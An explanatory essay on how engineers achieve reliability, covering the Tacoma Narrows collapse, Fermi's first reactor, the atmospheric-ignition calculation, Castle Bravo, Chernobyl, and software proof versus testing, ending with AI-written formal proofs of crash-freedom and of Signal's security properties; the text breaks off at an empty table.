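Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ and θ″ are its rate of change and acceleration, and ω sets the natural frequency. The term b represents damping from friction in the structure, and a represents the effect of the wind, which grows with wind speed. When a exceeds b, the twists grow in proportion to e^((a−b)t/2). If the difference is 0.02 per second, each five-second twist is 5 per cent larger than the last, and a twist of one degree reaches 45 degrees in just over six minutes. A steady wind is enough to cause this growth, and a stronger wind makes the twists grow faster, whereas resonance would fade once the wind rose past the speed that matched the bridge's natural frequency.

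Song and colleagues simulated the bridge and the air around it on a supercomputer. They found that vortices did synchronize with the earlier up-and-down waves, so something like the textbook explanation works for the bouncing people had seen for months. The twisting was self-excited, and it grew at a wind speed of 20 miles per hour but not at 18.

Arioli and Gazzola, in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015), offer a rival explanation, in which large vertical waves can turn into twisting because of how the structure stretches and bends, without any force from the wind. Song and colleagues tested this by switching off the simulated wind after twisting had begun, and the twisting stopped growing. When they kept the wind and prevented all vertical movement, the deck still twisted. This is good evidence for self-excitation, but their simulation omits both structural friction and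 the midspan ties between the deck and the cables. On the real bridge, one of those ties slipped at about the time the twisting began. Until then the ties may have kept the deck from twisting, even in winds at twice the critical speed.

### The inquiry and the wind tunnel

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff. Ammann was hardly neutral, since he had designed the George Washington Bridge and had worked with Moisseiff on the Bronx-Whitestone. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941; conclusions reprinted in Griggs 2022), found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. The investigators attributed the failure to the bridge's "extraordinary degree of flexibility" and warned that tests of rigidity against static forces do not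 necessarily apply to moving ones. They blamed nobody for the design and doubted that extra cables could have saved the bridge.

More accurate calculations of the same kind would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010) quotes the German engineer Joachim Scheer, who found hardly any structural failure that "could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". In Scheer's view, most failures happen because designers never considered some possibility or were rash. At Tacoma, the calculations left out the wind forces produced by the deck's own motion. Such an omission is especially dangerous when a theory is otherwise good, because designers then have sound reasons to remove material that seems unnecessary.

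Aeronautical engineers already knew about this mechanism. Early airplanes had suffered from flutter, in which a wing or tail shakes itself apart, and by the mid-1930s aerodynamicists had a firm theory of it for thin wings, according to Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002). The theory did not work for bridges because air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from a blunt deck. Scanlan thinks a colleague who applied the wing theory to Tacoma in the 1940s clearly misused it.

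Engineers measured the forces instead. For the inquiry, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology twisted a model of a short section of the deck in a wind tunnel and recorded how the damping changed as the wind speed increased. The critical speed from these tests agrees well with Song and colleagues' simulation. From about 1970, Scanlan and his students developed this into a design method. They measured how the wind force on a section model depended on the model's position and speed, then used the results to calculate how a whole bridge would behave. For the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, such predictions came within 10 per cent of the behavior of a large model of the whole span. Durand and Lesley had combined measurement and theory in much the same way for propellers.

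The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in 1950, with open trusses 33 feet deep and grates in the deck to let air through. Its span is 85 times the depth of its trusses, which makes it stockier than Eldridge's design. Bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design believe it would still be standing had it been built. WSDOT says the federal government now requires wind tunnel tests for bridges built with its money. According to Scanlan, wind has not destroyed a comparable bridge since 1940, but the original Tacoma bridge was not the only risky design of its time. A section model of the Golden Gate Bridge also twisted violently in the wind tunnel, and the bridge's owners stiffened its deck in about 1955.

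### A collapse every thirty years

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures came about 30 years apart. Engineers Ireland's *The 30-year failure cycle* lists the dates as 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970. Each failure involved a different type of bridge. Sibly and Walker argued that designers who succeed with a type keep making it longer, lighter or cheaper, until some effect that did not matter in the early examples brings one down. According to Discover, Petroski suggests that a new generation of engineers takes 30 years to replace those who remember the last disaster.

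The regular spacing of the failures may reflect how Sibly and Walker chose them. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three are picked at random, the odds that all three fall within a year and a half of perfectly even spacing are about 1 in 11,000. But Sibly and Walker chose dramatic failures, and their list leaves out the suspension bridges wrecked by wind in 1854, 1864 and 1889. If they had about 40 serious failures to choose from, they could expect to find roughly one near each of the evenly spaced dates. The last date also represents several collapses. Steel box-girder bridges collapsed in Wales and Australia in 1970, and another fell in 1973 in East Germany, where the government kept it secret, according to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*.

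A better test of the pattern is its prediction that the next failure would come in about 2000. Petroski's *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004) proposed footbridges as the next case. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed alarmingly under pedestrians in 2000, but it did not collapse. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Discover suggested that the predicted disaster might have arrived seven years late. If both events count as successes, the pattern predicts little. The Minneapolis collapse does not fit the explanation either, because the bridge was an ordinary 40-year-old truss. Investigators found that its designers had made some of the steel plates at the joints about half as thick as needed.

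## Nuclear energy, where the first failure could not be allowed

Engineers learned a great deal from the collapse at Tacoma, which killed only a dog. Two years later, physicists prepared to start the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a disused football field in Chicago. A runaway reaction there could have spread radioactive material over the city, so they could not learn by building reactors until one failed.

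The discovery that made reactors conceivable came from experiments whose results theory had not predicted. Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in 1934 but believed he had made new, heavier elements. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and were astonished to find barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained that the uranium nucleus had split (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946, *The First Pile*). After that, theory came before the device, and by the spring of 1939 physicists knew that a chain reaction might be possible, more than three years before anyone produced one.

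### Measuring a reactor before building it

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape instead, and material in the reactor absorbs others. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and the reaction continues at a steady rate.

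Fermi's reactor was a "pile" of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Nobody could reliably calculate k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from first principles, because it depended on the purity of the materials. But a small pile loses so many neutrons through its surface that it cannot sustain a chain reaction, so Fermi's team could safely measure one and calculate what k would be in an infinitely large pile, where no neutrons escape. This value, k∞, describes the quality of the materials and their arrangement.

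The team put neutron sources at the bottom of a pile about 8 feet square and 10 feet high, and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. If a is the width of the pile and b is the height over which the neutron intensity falls by a factor of 2.72, then

k∞ = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where L reflects how far a neutron typically travels before something absorbs it. In one pile, a was 257 centimetres and L² was 712 square centimetres. With k∞ at exactly 1, the intensity would have fallen by a factor of 2.72 every 57.8 centimetres. It actually took 62.7 centimetres, because fission was replacing some of the lost neutrons, and this gives a k∞ of 1.032. Purer graphite raised the figure to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of uranium oxide raised it to 1.07, according to Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government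 later declassified.

The same theory gives the radius at which a spherical pile becomes critical:

R = πL/√(k∞ − 1)

If L² is 700 square centimetres, a pile with a k∞ of 1.03 needs a radius of 4.8 metres. A pile with a k∞ of 1.05 needs a radius of only 3.7 metres and less than half as much material. Small impurities therefore mattered a great deal. German physicists tested graphite contaminated with boron, which absorbs neutrons, and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work.

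Fermi's group had to tinker too. An early pile at Columbia University had a k∞ of only 0.87, partly because its uranium sat in iron cans that absorbed neutrons. The physicists built thirty small piles before they finished the full-sized one.

### Approaching the critical point

The values of k∞ measured in the small piles turned out to be too low by 0.003 or 0.004. An error in that direction is dangerous because the pile then becomes critical sooner than expected. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates.

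This did not catch the builders out, because they measured the neutrons as the pile grew. If k∞ were exactly 1, the neutron activity A at the centre would increase with the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would stay the same. In a pile with a higher k∞, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. Fermi recorded these values:

| Layers completed | Activity, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
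|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two values of R²/A reaches zero just before the 56th layer. A line through the values for layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at the 53rd, so a forecast made at that stage would have put the critical point slightly too early, which is a safe error. The builders stopped at layer 57. Well before then, they had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that any one strip could keep the pile below critical.

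On 2 December 1942 they removed all the strips but one, and a physicist named George Weil pulled out the last in stages. Uranium constantly emits a few neutrons by itself, and a pile below critical multiplies them. If S neutrons appear, they produce kS in the next generation, k²S in the one after that, and so on, for a total of

S + kS + k²S + … = S/(1 − k)

This is 100 times S when k is 0.99 and 1,000 times S when k is 0.999. So after each pull, the intensity should climb and then level off at a height that shows how close k is to 1. Allardice and Trapnell report that Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments that morning. At 3:25 in the afternoon he asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and said that this time the trace would not level off. It kept climbing, and Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, reaching about half a watt.

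Fermi backed up his calculations with emergency measures to protect Chicago. One man stood ready with an axe to cut a rope and release an emergency rod, and three others stood above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it if needed. Fermi also approached criticality through a long series of small steps rather than in a single attempt. Each step was much like the one before, and he could reverse any of them.

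### Why the reaction grew slowly

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. If an average of ℓ seconds passes between one generation of neutrons and the next, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.72 in a time of

T = ℓ/(k − 1)

Most neutrons leave a nucleus at the instant it splits. If these prompt neutrons were the only ones, and took a thousandth of a second to produce the next generation, T would be 0.001/0.0006, or 1.7 seconds. Unless something stopped it, the reaction would grow by a factor of about 4 million billion within a minute, too fast for anyone to control by sliding a strip of cadmium in and out by hand.

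But the fragments of split nuclei release a few more neutrons later. Suppose that these delayed neutrons make up 0.7 per cent of the total and appear 13 seconds late on average. The average time between generations is then

(0.993 × 0.001) + (0.007 × 13) = 0.09 seconds

or roughly 0.1 seconds, almost all of it due to the delayed neutrons. T becomes 0.1/0.0006, or about 170 seconds, and the reaction grows by only about 43 per cent in a minute. This simple average somewhat understates the speed, since Fermi found that the intensity doubled roughly every minute. That was still slow enough for an operator to hold the pile steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then.

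Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable only while the reaction depends on them. If the multiplication factor k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction of the neutrons, about 0.007, prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing, and the reactor period T drops to a fraction of a second. Even with every absorber removed, the Chicago pile's k exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of that amount.

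Fermi's problem was also unusually simple. At half a watt the pile hardly warmed up and needed no coolant, so once he had chosen the materials, almost everything depended on k∞, L and the size of the pile. Neutrons behave the same way in small and large piles, except that they are less likely to escape from a large one, and the theory accounted for that. Samuel Langley, the Smithsonian's secretary, had also scaled up a successful model, but enlarging an airplane changes the stresses in its wings.

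### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists planning an atomic bomb had to consider whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy, it would ignite the neighbouring air too, and the reaction might spread around the Earth. The physicists could not test this on a small scale first.

The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast electrons in the hot air would lose energy as escaping radiation. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction cannot spread. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei react about as often as their size would allow. Even with this assumption, the losses were greater at every temperature. The "only disquieting feature", in a passage quoted by Today I Found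 Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, was that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6.

That margin applied at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946), a leading theorist on the bomb project, estimated that the air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. Even at 20 million degrees, the temperature at the centre of a star, some of the most likely fusion reactions take millions of years, which is about 10¹⁴ times too long for an explosion. Bethe also argued that the calculation relied on known physics, because the particles would have less energy than those physicists routinely used in laboratories, and theory had proved reliable at such energies.

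Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their report in August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic bomb test, though physicists had done similar calculations before the test. The report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* casts doubt on whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

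The report offered a guarantee that nitrogen could not react fast enough, rather than a probability. This did not require knowing the actual reaction rate. The report acknowledged that its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and it called for more work. It would have been better to finish that work before the first test, because nobody could have corrected a mistake afterwards.

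### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* records that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

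Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say the usual story about Bravo is false. In that story, Bravo is a perfect example of an omitted mechanism, because its designers overlooked a reaction in the more common of the fuel's two forms of lithium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise blames the error on an underestimate of what the lithium fuel would contribute. Physicists did know little about the reaction at the time, and by July 1954 they had raised their estimate of how readily it occurs more than sixfold. But when scientists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, the reaction added little to it. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore got similar results with different programs.

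Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real cause may never be known. They give no figures from the new calculations, so outsiders cannot check them, but agreement between two laboratories is still better evidence than a much-repeated anecdote.

Whatever the cause, the designers' prediction of Bravo's yield was wrong by a factor of more than two. That error is larger than the safety factor of 1.6 for the atmosphere, but the two numbers mean different things. The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, which could miss in either direction, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately chosen assumptions that exaggerated the danger to the atmosphere. Planners could have treated Bravo's yield in the same way and kept people much farther from the test. They needed to,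 because a bomb cannot be brought to full power in steps, with a measurement at each one.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a turbine generator test destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet engineers had known about one of the reactor's most dangerous flaws for three years.

The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, more neutrons survived and k could rise, producing more heat and steam. The design documents stated that steam would lower k. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives later calculations showing that this was true only of fresh fuel. As the fuel aged, the designers allowed operators to remove extra absorbers, and the effect reversed, so tests on a newly fuelled reactor would have been falsely reassuring. In a reactor that had been running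 for some time, losing all the water would have raised k by four or five times the share of delayed neutrons, far beyond the point where those neutrons make control possible.

The control rods also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. If nearly all the rods were out, an emergency shutdown could at first speed up the reaction, and the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

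Engineers discovered this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant of the same type. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but never did. Nobody put the precautions he recommended into the operating instructions either. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The operators had a rule that would have helped, which required them to shut the reactor down if the control rods in the core amounted to fewer than 15 fully inserted ones. They thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not know that steam became more dangerous as they withdrew rods. The computer that calculated the number stood 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. About a minute before the surge, the number was eight, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Anatoly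 Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in the same magazine that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that a low number could make the emergency system increase the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. He had an interest in defending the operators, but the IAEA report also concludes that they did not understand why the limit mattered for safety.

In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on flagrant violations by the operators, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted this. By 1992 the advisers gave the reactor's design much more of the blame. They found, for example, that no rule had forbidden the low power at which the operators ran the reactor. They still criticised the staff for running it for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling system disconnected.

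Chernobyl's designers had a much harder problem than Fermi had. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, changed k, as did steam, the age of the fuel and the positions of the control rods, and their effects varied across the core. The core was nearly 12 metres across, and shortly before the accident its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors.

Physics could explain the problem at Chernobyl. After the Soviet Union released data on the accident in 1986, some Western analysts found that steam alone could not easily account for such a violent power surge. They looked for another cause and worked out that the control rods could have added to it. Soviet experts publicly confirmed the effect the following year.

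## Proving software correct or testing it

Every instruction in a program has an exact definition, so a programmer can in principle prove, before running the program, that it will always give the right answer. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of the Chernobyl core that exactly, because steam, xenon and ageing fuel all changed it. Software should therefore be where principled design has the best chance of beating tinkering. Yet for half a century programmers made software reliable mostly by running it and fixing what went wrong. Proofs about ordinary programs started to become affordable only in 2026, when AI systems began to write them.

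### Proving three lines of code

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a system for reasoning about programs. Its basic unit is the Hoare triple:

{precondition} program {postcondition}

The precondition is what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition is what will then be true if the program finishes. The program in the table below swaps two numbers, x and y, without extra storage. The symbol := means "becomes", and a and b are the starting values of x and y.

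| Line | x afterwards | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b |
| x := x + y | a + b | b |
| y := x − y | a + b | (a + b) − b = a |
| x := x − y | (a + b) − a = b | a |

The full triple is

{x = a and y = b} x := x + y; y := x − y; x := x − y {x = b and y = a}

The table is a proof because its algebra holds for all values of a and b. Testing every case would be impractical. Modern computers usually handle whole numbers of 64 binary digits, and two of these can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

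Hoare gave a rule for each kind of instruction, so a long program can be proved correct by combining proofs of its parts. Loops are the hardest because the prover has to find a statement that stays true after every pass. For a loop that adds up a list, the statement is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. The precondition and postcondition together form a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers.

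Even the swap can go wrong, because the algebra holds only if changing x leaves y alone. Suppose another part of the program calls the swap with x and y as two names for the same place in memory, which holds the number 5. The first line changes the 5 to 10 and the second changes the 10 to 0, so the original value is lost.

Experts have made similar mistakes. Jon Bentley's popular book *Programming Pearls* (1986) presents a proof of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the result. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the same step into Java's standard library, reported that it failed on lists of more than about a billion items because the sum was too big for the computer's number format and came out negative. The proof left out this limit because it treated the positions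 as mathematical integers, which have no largest value. The bug was in Java for about nine years before it broke anyone's program. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had sensibly warned a colleague that he had only proved some code correct, "not tried it".

### Dijkstra's case and the objection to it

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was the best-known advocate of proof. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) repeats his most famous argument, that testing can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. In 1972 Dijkstra argued that programmers should develop the proof and the program together, rather than prove a finished program correct, because people who have to prove every step will choose a program simple enough to prove. Proof would then help them design software as well as check it.

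In the late 1970s DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification would fail in its main purpose of making people more confident that software works. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. By one estimate, mathematicians published more than 200,000 theorems a year, and a fair number turned out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found its fatal flaw for eleven years. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group had reached contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's.

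DeMillo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, arguing about it, finding simpler proofs of it and using it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because such proofs are long, dull and of no use for anything else. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic prover and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" followed by a 20,000-line proof. They also pointed out that real programs deal with messy human activity, so their specifications are long and messy too.

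Computers have since weakened the first of these objections. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs formally enough that a small piece of software, the kernel, can check every step. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed such a proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Rocq. It is about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel would reject a proof with a gap like Kempe's, even if nobody but its author had read it. But the kernel can't check whether a messy specification describes what the software should do.

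### Reliable without proof

By 1996 even Hoare accepted that software had become reliable largely without his methods. He recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to severely limit the size of programs, because professionals left one to ten errors in every thousand lines they delivered. Instead, telephone exchanges were running without interruption on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. One analysis attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten to software errors, mostly wrong doses of radiation in cancer treatment.

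Hoare gave credit to ordinary engineering habits: good management, testing, repair in use and over-engineering. Managers had the most experienced people review a specification before anyone wrote code, and sent designs back if the reviewers were not satisfied. In a well-run company, managers took a failed test as a sign that something was wrong with how the programmers worked, and changed that as well as the code. Programmers over-engineered, much as a cautious builder uses a thicker beam than the calculations require. They added checks for errors that should never happen, so that one fault would not bring down the whole system.

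Fixing bugs after they caused failures in use worked surprisingly well. Hoare compared it to swatting the mosquitoes that bite instead of draining the swamp, which is the proper cure. He explained that some bugs cause failures right away and others hardly ever do. A program might have ten bugs that each cause a failure once in a thousand runs, and a thousand bugs that each cause one once in a billion runs. Fixing the first ten would reduce the failure rate from about one in a hundred runs to one in a million, although 99 per cent of the bugs would remain.

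This is iterative design, and it depends on having many users who can survive the early failures. The European rocket Ariane 5 had no such users on its first flight, in June 1996, three months after Hoare presented his paper. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that large, so engineers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster, and the conversion failed. The main and backup guidance units both shut down because they ran the same program, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. In Hoare's terms, Ariane 5 violated a precondition of the program, and the successful flights of Ariane 4 had tested the program only where that precondition held.

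Hoare still thought research on proof had been useful, because it had given programmers many of the concepts they used to organise and review their code, even when they proved nothing. For example, they could write in the code what should be true at a given line, and a reviewer can find a mistake in reasoning much more easily than in code. Hoare thought practice lagged about twenty years behind research.

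### How much testing is enough

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Simple statistics show that testing cannot demonstrate a rate that low.

If a program fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set this chance to 5 per cent:

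(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails less than 1 per cent of the time. A program that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300.

The same formula applies to hours of running time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines. Ten machines running for a year without a failure would show only that failures are rarer than about one in 29,000 hours. If the system fails and a programmer fixes the bug, the count should strictly start again, because the repair may have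 introduced a new one.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, and they also ruled out getting around it by combining separately written versions of a program. Suppose two teams write the same program separately, and testing shows that each version fails in about one hour out of 100,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that, in a million tests of 27 versions of one program, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Measuring directly how often two versions fail together would again take billions of hours.

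The 3/n formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the program. Ariane 4's flights, however many there were, were not a fair sample of Ariane 5's. A proof can cover untested conditions, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either, because nobody can show that the chance of its assumptions being wrong is that low.

### What the early proofs cost and where the bugs were

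The classic example of a verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. It has 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines a year. Testing and use had uncovered 16 errors before verification of the C code began, and the proof work uncovered 144 more. But few companies could have paid for so much expert labour, even for an important program.

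The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had removed much of the need for that assumption with CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published an unusually fair comparison between CompCert and ordinary compilers. They built a tool that writes random C programs. Each program should print the same result whichever compiler translates it, so if the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed at times and silently produced wrong code. They found some bugs in CompCert, but none in the parts with a proof. After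 about six years of processor time, the latest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find any wrong-code errors.

Some of CompCert's bugs were in a part of the compiler that Leroy's team had not verified. Another came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions. The next program in the chain rejected them.

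In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep several computers working together. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. One bug let an incorrect program pass verification if the prover crashed.

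These studies are good evidence that proving software correct works, but they also show its weakness. Where the proofs applied, they eliminated the kinds of bug that testers kept finding in rival programs. The remaining bugs, which Fonseca's team found by reading and testing the code, came from assumptions about what lay outside the proof. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge similarly failed because of a force that a sound theory left out.

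### AI writes the proofs

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary use. He argued in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) that writing proofs suits language models unusually well because their fabrications do little harm. The proof checker rejects any false step, and the model has to try again. Within a year, two large projects supported his prediction.

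The first was a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. They started from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which bombards open-source software with random inputs to see whether anything crashes. Each of these tests enters a library of code at a particular point. The researchers automatically turned the tests into specifications, and Anthropic's model Claude proved that the programs met them, at 239 entry points in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which amounts to this triple:

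{the input is any string of bytes under 64 megabytes} run the test program {it has exited normally}

A program exits normally if it does not crash, misuse memory or fail a check that programmers wrote into it. Each proof covers every possible input, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs are about the compiled machine instructions, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. But they assume that real computers behave like the researchers' model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a type whose design is public.

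Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 17 years. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), cites about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

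While trying to prove that the libraries could not crash, Claude found hundreds of bugs that random tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its reserved memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Proof did better than testing in this direct comparison on the same code, but the comparison was uneven because years of random tests had already removed the bugs that were easiest to find.

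The second project, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, proved less about whether the code could crash and much more about whether it did what it was meant to do. The messaging app Signal encrypts conversations so that only the participants can read them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code that does this. One agent helped people write the specifications, and others wrote proofs in the language Lean. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

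Two of the properties limit the damage when an attacker steals keys. Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages. To ensure this, Signal repeatedly computes a new key from the old one, using a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and then deletes the old key. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again after an attacker loses access to a phone. The phones keep mixing new random secrets into their keys, so the attacker cannot work out the new keys from the stolen ones. The agents also proved that an outsider cannot forge messages from either person in the conversation, and that the initial exchange that sets up their shared key stays secret.

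The team used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is unbreakable and establishes whether an attacker who can intercept, alter and resend messages could obtain a key. A computational proof allows the attacker any practical calculation and shows that success would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is too hard. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the initial exchange against a future quantum computer.

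The agents worked on a small command-line program, linked to libsignal, that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. They did not verify the Signal app itself. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists what the ten theorems leave out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and the use of one account on several devices. The theorems also leave out side channels, which are leaks through things such as timing or power consumption, and they assume that the basic cryptographic methods are sound.

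The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. As a check, the researchers put two old Signal bugs back into the code, and the agents proved that each one broke a security property. This is reassuring because it shows that the system doesn't declare everything secure, but two known bugs are a small test.

Reported lengths for the Signal proof differ. Chaudhuri and colleagues put it at about 6.5 million lines, and DeepMind's announcement, as quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), gives "over six million". But the short description attached to the same announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives "over three million". The 6.5 million figure is the one to use, since it comes from the technical paper and fits the announcement's main text. The lower number is probably left over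 from an earlier stage of the work.

| Project | Code | Property | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
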